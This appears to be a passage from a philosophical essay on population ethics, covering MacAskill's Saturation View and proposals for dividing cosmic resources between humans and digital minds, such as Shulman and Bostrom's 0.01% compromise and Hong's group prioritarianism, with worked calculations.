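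Tarsney and Thomas calculate how the size of the background population affects the value of preventing a catastrophe. In their example, ten billion people with an average welfare of 1 face a 50% risk of losing a future of 10^17 people with an average welfare of 2. Any background population has an average welfare of 0. With no background population, the average view implies that people should give up only 0.00000002 of their average welfare to reduce the risk by one in 100 million. With a background population of 10^13 the figure is 0.00004, and with 10^20 it is 0.2, almost exactly the same as on the critical-level view.

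The background of 10^13 is meant to answer the objection that a mouse shouldn't count as much as a person. It comes from weighting past mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and is still a thousand times the present human population.

This assumes that finitely many individuals exist and that everyone who ever lives counts, including the dead and the very distant. Someone who accepts the average view could avoid the result by averaging only over people their choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this can put people with the same values in conflict. Suppose Alice can create either a person with welfare 0, who dies before Bob chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who lives after he chooses. Bob then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

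If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores that life and prefers to add one person at 6, so the average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob prefers to add three people at 5, because they do more to offset the bad life, and the average is 3.5. Alice therefore creates the person at −1. Yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5 to this outcome.

### The Saturation View

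On all these views, it makes no difference whether the people in a large population live different lives or exactly the same one, but it matters a great deal on the Saturation View. MacAskill developed that view with Tarsney and set it out in a draft that Forethought published in April 2026.

MacAskill starts with an argument that most existing views favour a world of copies. Suppose three people lead very different lives, with welfare levels of 9, 9.5 and 10. Under the Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses, so raising everyone to 10 makes the outcome better. Under a second principle, Anonymity, two outcomes are equally good if they have the same number of people at each welfare level. Three people at 10 who lead different lives are then as good as three copies of the person who started at 10. The three copies are therefore better than the original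 three people.

Most prominent population views accept both Pareto and Anonymity, so with fixed resources they recommend finding the kind of mind that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and running it as many times as possible. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. He thinks a future with a wide range of excellent lives would be better, even if some were slightly less good than the best one. He keeps the two principles only for comparisons in which the types of lives or experiences stay the same.

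The theory places every possible type of experience on a map, with similar types close together. Each experience adds intensity at its own point, in proportion to its welfare, and somewhat less at nearby points. A concave, bounded curve φ then turns the intensity at each point into illumination. In symbols, the value of an outcome is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

where s is a point on the map, C(s) is the most value available there, and I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities from good and bad experiences. The total value has a ceiling because each point can be only so bright and the values of C(s) add up to a finite amount.

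In MacAskill's illustration, the map is a grid of nine squares, each worth at most 1, and a strongly positive experience adds value to its own square and the squares around it. One type of experience can add value to at most six squares, so the total stays below 6 however many copies there are. With a varied population, the total can get arbitrarily close to 9.

The difference between copies and varied lives is clearer on a larger map. Suppose each life has a welfare of 1 and covers only its own point on the map, and n copies of the same life are together worth 1,000n/(n + 1,000).

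| Number of lives | Value if all are copies | Value if all are different |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 1.996 | 1.998 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 999,001 |

On the Saturation View, a million copies of a life have about a thousandth of the value of a million different lives, but the second copy is worth almost as much as the first. In a second Forethought post, MacAskill contrasts this with Unification, the view that identical experiences count as one. On the Saturation View, changing the colour of a background object makes almost no difference to a copy's value, because the two lives are still very close together on the map.

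If the map has a million such points, the ceiling on value is a billion. A society that spreads its lives evenly across the map gets 99% of the value it would have if every life counted in full when it has ten million lives, but only half when it has a billion. MacAskill thinks getting close to the real ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. He also suggests that copies may add almost their full value until their number is very large. Value could therefore stay close to linear in resources over a huge range, as long as people kept using the resources for new kinds of lives.

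The ceiling also avoids the linear view's implication that long shots are worth taking. Suppose someone repeatedly takes a gamble that multiplies welfare by ten but carries a 0.1% risk of losing everything. After 50,000 gambles, the chance that anything is left is about 2 in 10^22. Every one of these gambles is worthwhile on a linear view, but on the Saturation View they eventually stop being so. At that point, the extra welfare could come only from more lives like those that already exist in abundance.

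To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill also assumes that experiences barely worth having can cover only a small part of the range of possible experiences, so even an unlimited number of them has less value than a rich and varied world. He defends this by noting that a bike ride can be almost neutral, but a moment of creative insight can't.

### Whether variety matters in itself

MacAskill argues that variety is valuable by comparing two very long lives. One contains many kinds of wonderful experience, and the other repeats the best moment forever without boredom. He thinks most people would choose the first. If variety improves one long life, it may also improve a world of many lives.

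Several readers who commented on Forethought's summary of the draft weren't convinced. One argued that the example counts variety twice. In this reader's view, people value variety because monotony makes their own lives worse, but the example stipulates that the repeated moment stays just as good. Anyone who accepts that has no reason left to object to repetition. MacAskill had anticipated a version of this objection and says he still has the intuition. But people may be imagining the boredom that the example rules out, as with Parfit's drab eternity.

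Elliott Thornley objected that replacing the copies with varied lives makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. In his Forethought replies, MacAskill points out that this objection also rules out many other values. Someone who thinks that art or wild nature matters for its own sake must also accept that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life gives up the best possible moment at many times, yet their life as a whole may be better.

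The comparison with a single life is weaker than it looks, because someone who gives up a perfect afternoon for an ordinary one also gets the richer life that results. A person who has a worse life for the sake of variety across the universe gets nothing in return. MacAskill accepts that the analogy works best for those who think the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance.

Another reader suggested that the monoculture problem might disappear under a different account of welfare. If good relationships make a life go better and require people to differ from one another, a world of identical people would have less welfare. The best plan might then be to copy whole communities, and many copies of an improved Earth seem less objectionable than many copies of one blissful mind.

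A reader named Vitalik worried that if a billion people already have moderately good lives, it might be best to give extra resources to one person who becomes a wealthy tycoon, since no such life exists yet. MacAskill replied that welfare isn't part of an experience's type, so making someone better off doesn't by itself create variety. He accepts that an unequal outcome can be better if it is also more varied.

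### Dependence on distant lives

On the Saturation View, the value of a new life depends on whether similar lives exist elsewhere. If a billion copies of the life in the table already exist in a distant galaxy, another copy here is worth about a trillionth as much as the first. A commenter on the Forethought summary found it very hard to accept that a deep and happy life could add almost nothing because of strangers nobody here will ever meet.

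MacAskill answers in the draft that lives affect one another's value only when they are very similar and exist in enormous numbers. Ancient Egyptians and aliens make no difference unless their experiences resemble those that we could create. He thinks it would be reasonable to prefer something new if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times. The commenter replied that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous numbers, so a theory designed to avoid it can't dismiss other large cases as abnormal. That seems right, although the dependence is still much narrower than on the average view, where every life affects the value of every other.

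Distant lives also affect whether value levels off. If a billion copies of a life exist elsewhere, adding a thousand more here has almost exactly a thousand times the value of adding one. In parts of the map that other civilisations have already filled, value is therefore nearly linear in what we add, for the same reason as under a ceiling on the whole universe's value, but each addition is worth very little. In parts that nobody has reached, the first additions are worth much more, and value levels off as we fill them.

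In an infinite universe, every type of experience may already exist infinitely many times. A reader of the Forethought replies pointed out that no finite action could then make the world better. The draft suggests either accepting that such a world is already perfect as far as good experiences go or, as MacAskill prefers, measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, a system that includes infinite and infinitely small quantities. An extra good experience then adds an infinitely small amount of value, which breaks ties between options. This keeps the ranking sensible, but any difference elsewhere on the map that is not infinitely small would outweigh the extra experience.

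### Very bad worlds

If bad experiences level off in value as good ones do, extra suffering matters less when there is already a lot of it. Suppose a billion people suffer the same torture and each of their lives has a welfare of −1. On the curve used for the table, a billion more victims would lower the value of the outcome by only 0.0005. A single life of a new type, with a welfare of 0.001, would outweigh the suffering of the additional billion. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and he considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

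He could avoid it by counting suffering without limit. But then even a minuscule chance of enough slightly bad lives could outweigh a near-certain utopia, which would bring back the fanaticism that the ceiling was meant to remove. He also argues that any view with a floor has a similar problem under uncertainty. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. A view with a floor could favour a plan that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion terrible ones in the second. A very distant floor would make such cases extremely rare but wouldn't eliminate them.

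Some readers also denied that a thousand different tortures are worse than one torture repeated a thousand times, when the total suffering is the same. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that they are worse. In his Forethought replies, he suggests treating all bad experiences as a single type, so that variety would matter only among good ones. This answers the objection, but additional suffering would still count for little once there was enough of it.

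### Why a ceiling and not a logarithm

The map has no independent basis. MacAskill says that its distances and sizes are mainly mathematical devices for producing a plausible theory, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises him for fitting them to his own moral intuitions. A commenter on the Forethought summary similarly objected to the assumption that barely good experiences occupy little of the map, since they might be just as varied as excellent ones. MacAskill replies in the draft that the map is meant to represent only variety worth having, which is itself a moral judgement. This is consistent, but it means that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is partly an assumption of the theory, so it can't be strong evidence for the theory.

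Another reader asked why illumination should have a ceiling, since a logarithm would also make each extra copy add less. With the curve 1,000 × ln(1 + n/1,000), a million copies would be worth about 6,900 instead of 999, still far less than a million different lives. So the intuition in favour of variety doesn't require a ceiling.

MacAskill doesn't answer this question in his published replies. The draft says that value has an upper bound because the map to illuminate is finite, but a finite map could still become brighter without limit if the brightness at each point grew logarithmically. The ceiling at each point depends on two further judgements: that no number of copies of one life could be better than a sufficiently rich and varied world, and that tiny chances of enormous outcomes shouldn't dominate decisions. With logarithmic growth, enough barely good lives could outweigh any given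 utopia, though the number required would be exponentially larger. Once people had covered a finite map, value would grow roughly as the logarithm of resources, just as total welfare does for a fixed population on the logarithmic curve.

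## Whether humans lose the advantage of needing only a small share

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide a very large stock of resources between humans and digital minds: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that the mixed division is about 99.99% as good as the best option on the total view, and perhaps more than 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human perspective. If so, people on either side should be willing to accept a lower chance of getting everything if that makes the mixed division more likely.

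The 99.99% figure follows if the welfare of digital minds is proportional to their resources, because losing 0.01% of their resources then reduces their welfare by 0.01%. The 90% figure depends on how quickly returns diminish for humans. Mathers complains in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that Shulman and Bostrom never explain where it comes from. They say only that digital minds would make the world astronomically rich, so he has to guess that the figure also relies on diminishing returns. He adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested that future technology might give people new and expensive ways to reach very high welfare.

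### What 0.01% would buy

The figure is easy to check on the logarithmic curve. If ten billion people equally share the output of 10^22 stars like the Sun, each has the output of a trillion stars. With a zero level of 100 watts per person, roughly the power a resting human body uses, that is 3.8 × 10^36 times the zero level and gives a welfare of 84.2. If they share only 0.01% of the total, each has the output of 100 million stars and a welfare of 75.0, which is 89% as much.

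So the estimate is slightly too high on this curve, but not by enough to matter. Changing the details makes little difference. If the stars were only a tenth as bright, the result would still be 89%. But the result does depend on the stock being astronomically large. If the stock were only the Sun's output, 0.01% of it would give people 73% of the welfare they could get from all of it. If each person's welfare has a ceiling, as on Hall and Jones's preferred curve, even that share of the Sun's output would give them practically 100%.

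Bostrom and Shulman later suggested other minimum shares, including a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person (0.001% for ten billion people) and a more ambitious share of about 10% for present-day humanity as a whole. The table compares these with the original compromise. Its last two columns give welfare as a percentage of what humans could have if they owned everything.

| Human share | Stars per person | Fixed population | Free population |
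|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 trillion | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100 billion | 97% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 89% | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 86% | 0.001% |

Cutting humans' share of resources to a tenth lowers total welfare by less than three percentage points if the population is fixed, but by nine tenths if the population can grow, because the greatest possible total is then proportional to resources. The loss is also nine tenths if the number of people is fixed but each can buy extra years of life at a constant price.

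The last column is less alarming than it looks, because at c*, 0.01% of the stars could support about 1.4 × 10^42 people, each with a welfare of 1. That is more than 10^30 times the total welfare of ten billion people who own the whole universe. A free population with a small share could be far larger and have far more welfare than any fixed one, but that share would no longer give it most of what it could use.

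### The argument that the advantage disappears

The case against the compromise has four premises:

1. A tiny share is enough for a fixed group only because its numbers and lifespans are fixed.
2. Technology will let humans turn extra resources into more people, copies or years at a constant cost.
3. Those people, copies and years count as gains from the perspective that matters.
4. Humans want such gains without limit, and nobody stops them from pursuing them.

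If all four premises are true, humans lose the advantage of needing only a small share, and 0.01% of the resources is worth only 0.01% as much as all of them. The mathematics supports premise 1. Premise 2 is plausible for minds that run on computers, but for humans it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Premises 3 and 4 are more doubtful.

Premise 3 depends on whose perspective counts. Someone alive today doesn't benefit from another human existing in a distant galaxy, unless they care about it. For that person, a 0.01% share is still worth 89%. Life extension is an exception because it benefits people who already exist. But a biological human at c* uses only 272 watts, so to use 100 million stars, that person would have to store energy for after the stars burn out, or become digital and run much faster.

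Whether a small share is enough for humanity as a group depends on what is good for the group. If it is the sum of all human welfare, the last column of the table applies. If it is that humanity survives and its members live well, a small share is plenty. An intermediate view is that people value their descendants as in Barro and Becker's model, where concern for each one falls as the number grows. With the model's parameter ε at one half, a share of 0.01% is then worth 1% as much as the whole.

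An impartial observer counts everyone's welfare equally, so the human share has no special importance to them. The argument therefore depends on a rather unusual perspective that gives possible humans the same weight as living ones but favors humans over digital minds. This perspective is coherent, and some people who want humanity to fill the universe may hold it, but it is not what most people mean by their own interests.

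### Whether people want more without limit

People might also have unlimited aims of their own. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that self-interested preferences can coherently be linear in resources. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or want more and more shrines to their own image.

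Even a very weak wish of this kind removes the advantage. Suppose someone values their own consumption logarithmically and also wants copies of themselves, but values each zero level of resources given to copies at only a billionth of a unit. They would raise their own consumption to a billion times the zero level, because up to that point extra consumption is worth more to them than extra copies. Everything beyond that would go to copies. If their holdings fell from a trillion stars to 100 million, their own consumption wouldn't change, but they would have 99.99% fewer copies. By their own standards, the smaller holding would be worth about 0.01% as much as the larger one.

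The content of the wish matters as much as its strength. If this person wanted there to be more happy lives, whoever lived them, digital minds could satisfy the wish with the other 99.99% of resources. The compromise is a bad deal only if the person wants things that digital minds won't provide, such as copies of themselves or human descendants.

Forethought also mentions positional goods, which people value because they have more of them than a rival does. If every human's holdings fall by the same proportion, humans keep their places relative to one another, so for these goods the fall hurts only those who want to outrank the digital minds.

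The behavior of rich people today is weak evidence that people keep wanting more however much they have. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, and much of the rest can do little for their own welfare. So humans may refuse a small share even if accepting it would hardly reduce their welfare.

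The last part of premise 4 is that nobody prevents expansion. Most humans may not want to expand, but the copies of a single person who did could soon outnumber everyone else. The human population would stay fixed only if a rule required it, or if those who expanded had to live on their own part of the human share.

So the argument fails for people with ordinary self-interested aims, but it holds for anyone who has an unlimited wish, even a weak one, that only humans or their own copies can fulfil. These people can still accept the compromise, but they have much more reason to fight over its terms.

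### What the total view recommends

The total view gives a different answer, because it has no separate place for what humans want. Suppose that digital minds produce λ units of welfare from each unit of resources, and that N humans consume c each. Total welfare is

W = N ln(c/c0) + λ(R − Nc)

Another unit of resources adds 1/c to a human's welfare and λ to that of digital minds. The two are equal when c = 1/λ, so this is the best amount to give each human, provided it is worth supporting humans at all. A human who consumes 1/λ has a welfare of ln(1/(λc0)). The same resources would have produced λ × 1/λ, or exactly 1 unit, among digital minds. Supporting the human therefore raises the total only if ln(1/(λc0)) is greater than 1, which means that

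λ < 1/(e c0)

The right-hand side is the human welfare yield. Each member of a fixed human population should get 1/λ if digital minds are less efficient than humans at c*, and nothing if digital minds are more efficient. The results below assume a human zero level of $1,000 a year.

| Digital yield relative to the human yield | Each human gets, if numbers are fixed | Humans get, if numbers are free |
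|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $2.7 million | Everything |
| 0.1 | $27,183 | Everything |
| 0.5 | $5,437 | Everything |
| 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 120 | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row uses the ratio from Shulman and Bostrom's energy example. If the number of humans can vary, the more efficient group should get all the resources. This changes the answer in the first three rows, where humans were already more efficient, but not in the last two.

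On the total view, diminishing returns do not protect humans who are less efficient than digital minds from losing their resources. Although the first few dollars do a poor person a lot of good, a human life uses $1,000 a year before it reaches zero welfare, and even at c* it yields less welfare per dollar than a digital mind would. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, for a simple utilitarian who can count on everyone to comply, humans should hand over all their resources and perish once they are no longer useful.

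A rule that protected humans' lives but not their standard of living could make things worse. If humans had to be kept alive but the total view still set their consumption, each would get 1/λ. This is below the zero level once digital minds are more than 2.7 times as efficient as humans, and at 120 times it is about $23 a year. Any protection for humans therefore has to include a standard of living.

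Such protection would take very few resources, since ten billion people at c* would use less than a hundred-trillionth of the Sun's output. The compromise gives humans a far larger share. On the total view, this sacrifices the digital lives that 10^18 stars could support, though that is still only 0.01% of what is available. Diminishing returns mean that treating humans as an exception requires few resources, but the exception itself needs a separate justification.

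Few of the standard alternatives to the total view give a reason not to replace humans with digital minds. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) considers replacing one happy human with ten digital minds that together use the same resources and each have 100 times the human's welfare. Total and average welfare both rise. Giving extra weight to the worse off still favors the replacement. If the value of a life is the square root of its welfare, the replacement multiplies total value by 100 instead of 1,000. On all these views, each further replacement is also an improvement, until no humans are left. Of the views Hong surveys, only strong person-affecting views avoid this result, by making the populations incomparable.

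Individuals with such enormous welfare may not appear soon. Caviola and Saad's respondents most often forecast that these individuals would account for none of digital minds' welfare after ten years, partly because there seemed to be little commercial reason to build them. But the result above doesn't require them, because ordinary minds with low running costs also have a high λ.

### Limits on reproduction and on copies' claims

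One way to preserve a human share is to ensure that copying a digital mind doesn't create a new claim on it. A basic income fund that paid out $100 trillion a year would give ten billion humans $10,000 each. If 990 billion digital minds joined with equal claims, everyone would get $100.

Mathers replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair. If humans need more to live on, they could get a higher basic income. If their payments were 120 times those of digital minds, each human in the example would get about $5,500. But paying according to need helps only if the number of claimants stops growing. If the number of digital minds grew a thousandfold, the human payment would fall to $12.

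Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on reproduction. They ask what humans would do if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably either require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would presumably change so that nobody could win an election by creating the most voters. A person might have to share one vote with all their copies. Rules that humans would accept for themselves in those circumstances may also be fair to digital minds.

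On the total view, a quota is objectionable because it prevents good lives. A bond is better in this respect, because the population can still grow as long as those who create new people pay for them from their own resources rather than the common fund. Both limits restrict the freedom to reproduce that humans now have, though few humans have ever been able to have enough children to bankrupt a welfare system.

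Limits on the claims of copies that already exist are harder to defend. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's idea that a person is anyone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what is good. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without being conscious, although they don't think any present system does. Such a system could split into duplicates and merge them again, so it is unclear how many votes it should have. Yet they maintain that these differences affect only which claims AI persons have. AI persons would still be "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", meaning they wouldn't need anyone's permission to make demands on society.

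If that is right, a copy with a thousandth of a vote has a serious complaint, because it never chose to be one of a thousand. A limit on making copies doesn't raise this complaint, since a copy that nobody makes has no claims. This is a good reason to set the rules before large numbers of digital minds exist.

Nicholas Agar argues, as Shulman and Bostrom report, that humans have reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would dominate their own. Not creating such beings would fully protect the human share, but on any view that values new good lives, it would also give up nearly all the value the future could contain.

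### Fixed shares for the founding groups

A society could give each group that exists at the start a fixed fraction of all resources, instead of limiting population growth. Any group that grew would have to live on its own share. Digital minds could then multiply without reducing what humans own, though growth in the human population would still leave less per person.

That last problem is a reason to divide the share among individuals. If humanity owned its share in common and paid every member equally, one person who made a trillion copies of themselves would leave the other ten billion people with about 1% of it. If each person instead owned a quadrillionth of all resources, as in Bostrom and Shulman's proposal, the copies would have to share their creator's ten million stars.

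Giving so much to whoever happened to exist first may seem arbitrary. A digital mind created a year after the division has done nothing to deserve less than one created a year before, and the same is true of a human child. Existing property rights do little to justify the division, since nearly all the resources are outside Earth, where hardly anybody owns anything. The best defence is probably the practical point that giving newcomers an equal share rewards whoever creates the most of them.

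The arrangement would also have to last. Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might happen at their historical rate but on a digital timescale. If such an upheaval occurs once a century at human speed, a society that runs a thousand times faster would have ten every calendar year, and a human would have to live through 800 in 80 years.

One possible safeguard is to create digital minds that want to uphold the human share, and to make sure these minds are the majority. Shulman and Bostrom compare the result to the way societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient, and designing a mind to accept a small share per head looks similar. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give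 a digital mind some preferences, because there is no natural default, and that a well-designed mind need not have suppressed wishes that conflict with those preferences. This answers the worry about inner conflict but doesn't show that the terms are fair, because a mind designed to accept unfair terms would be just as happy with them.

### Loyalty to one's own group

Humans may be justified in favouring other humans simply because they are human themselves. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they depend on who is acting. A parent has a special reason to help their own child, and states spend much more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, but neither has to claim that outsiders matter less in themselves.

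Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups, and they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also doubt that loyalty would follow the boundary between humans and machines, because someone may have closer ties to a digital colleague or assistant than to a human stranger on the other side of the world.

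*Eigenism* (2026) accepts that consequence. It ties moral weight to welfare that is connected to a community, and gives most weight to individuals who contribute something irreplaceable. A trillion similar minds with no shared history would have only a weak claim on humans' resources, while AI systems that had become part of society would have a stronger one. It would restrict AI systems' autonomy until they had become part of society. But existing members would decide who gets to join, and they would have an interest in keeping others out.

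If agent-relative reasons allow humans to favour humans, they also allow digital minds to favour their own kind. These reasons therefore protect the human share only while humans control the resources and least need the protection.

### Dividing resources under moral uncertainty

Someone who isn't sure which moral view is right has a reason to give something to each side. Suppose this person scores every division from 0 to 1 on two views. On the total view, the score is the share that goes to digital minds. On a human-centred view, it is the welfare of ten billion humans as a fraction of what they would have with all 10^22 stars. With confidence p in the total view, the human share that gives the highest average score is

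s = (1 − p)/(84.2 p)

| Confidence in the total view | Best human share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.13% |
| 99% | 0.012% |

By this method, the 0.01% in the compromise suits someone slightly more than 99% sure of the total view. A person evenly divided should give humans over a hundred times as much.

These results depend on diminishing returns for humans. If extra humans also added value without limit on the human-centred view, that view's score would equal the human share. The best division would then give everything to the side favoured by the view the person thought more likely to be right, even at 51% confidence. With equal confidence in both views, every division would average 0.5, whereas the 0.01% compromise averages about 0.95 when human numbers are fixed.

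The same objection applies to this choice of scale, because the size of the universe affects how much influence each view gets. Using the same units of welfare for both views would avoid this, but the total view would then dominate because much more digital welfare is at stake. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some methods recommend spending everything on super-beneficiaries even if this is unlikely to be the best use of resources. They find it more plausible to reserve something for existing humans. That is a judgement about which method to trust, so uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee humans a share.

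### Group prioritarianism

Hong tries to protect humans with a theory that counts nothing except welfare. Group prioritarianism gives extra weight to groups with less total welfare, instead of to worse-off individuals. If w_s and w_h are the total welfare of digital minds and of humans, the value of an outcome is

g(w_s) + g(w_h)

where g is a concave curve. The more welfare digital minds have, the less another unit of it adds, so at some point it is better to give resources to humans.

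Hong supports the idea with cases in which people seem to care about groups. In one, a new shopping mall would give 1,000 humans one unit of welfare a year each but wipe out 100 polar bears that have five units each. The mall would produce twice the welfare that the bears lose, yet many people would want to save the bears.

If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and g is the square root, the best human share is about 0.1%. At 10,000 times, it is 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If g is a logarithm, the best human share is about half.

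Hong's calculation assumes that human welfare is proportional to human resources, as it would be if the human population could grow freely. The theory can therefore protect humans even after they have lost the advantage of needing little, but it gives much less to humans who still have that advantage. With 10^22 stars, digital minds 1,000 times as efficient, and ten billion people whose welfare follows the logarithmic curve, humanity gets about 44 stars under the square root, compared with 10^19 if its welfare were proportional to resources. Under the logarithm, it gets 1.2% of all resources instead of half. A fixed population gains so little from further resources that even the extra weight doesn't justify giving it more.

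The theory also depends on how people draw the boundaries between groups. Digital minds may differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If they form 99 groups and g is a logarithm, a free human population gets 1% instead of half. Hong suggests that a group counts if belonging to it helps explain large differences in welfare, but leaves a full account for later.

Splitting a group can also raise the total value even when welfare falls. Suppose a group with a total welfare of 1,000 slightly oppresses its bald members, which leaves two groups with 500 and 499. If the value is the sum of the square roots of each group's welfare, it rises from 31.6 to 44.7. To avoid this, Hong proposes that outcomes with different groups are incomparable. The oppression then makes the world neither better nor worse. One also can't say whether a world with both humans and digital minds is better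 or worse than a world with humans alone.

A more basic objection is that a group's total welfare is a poor guide to how well off its members are. If ten billion comfortable humans had a welfare of 3 each and a quadrillion digital minds had only 0.1 each, the digital minds would have by far the larger total. With the square root, one more unit of welfare for a human would then count about 58 times as much as one more unit for a digital mind, although every digital mind is much worse off.
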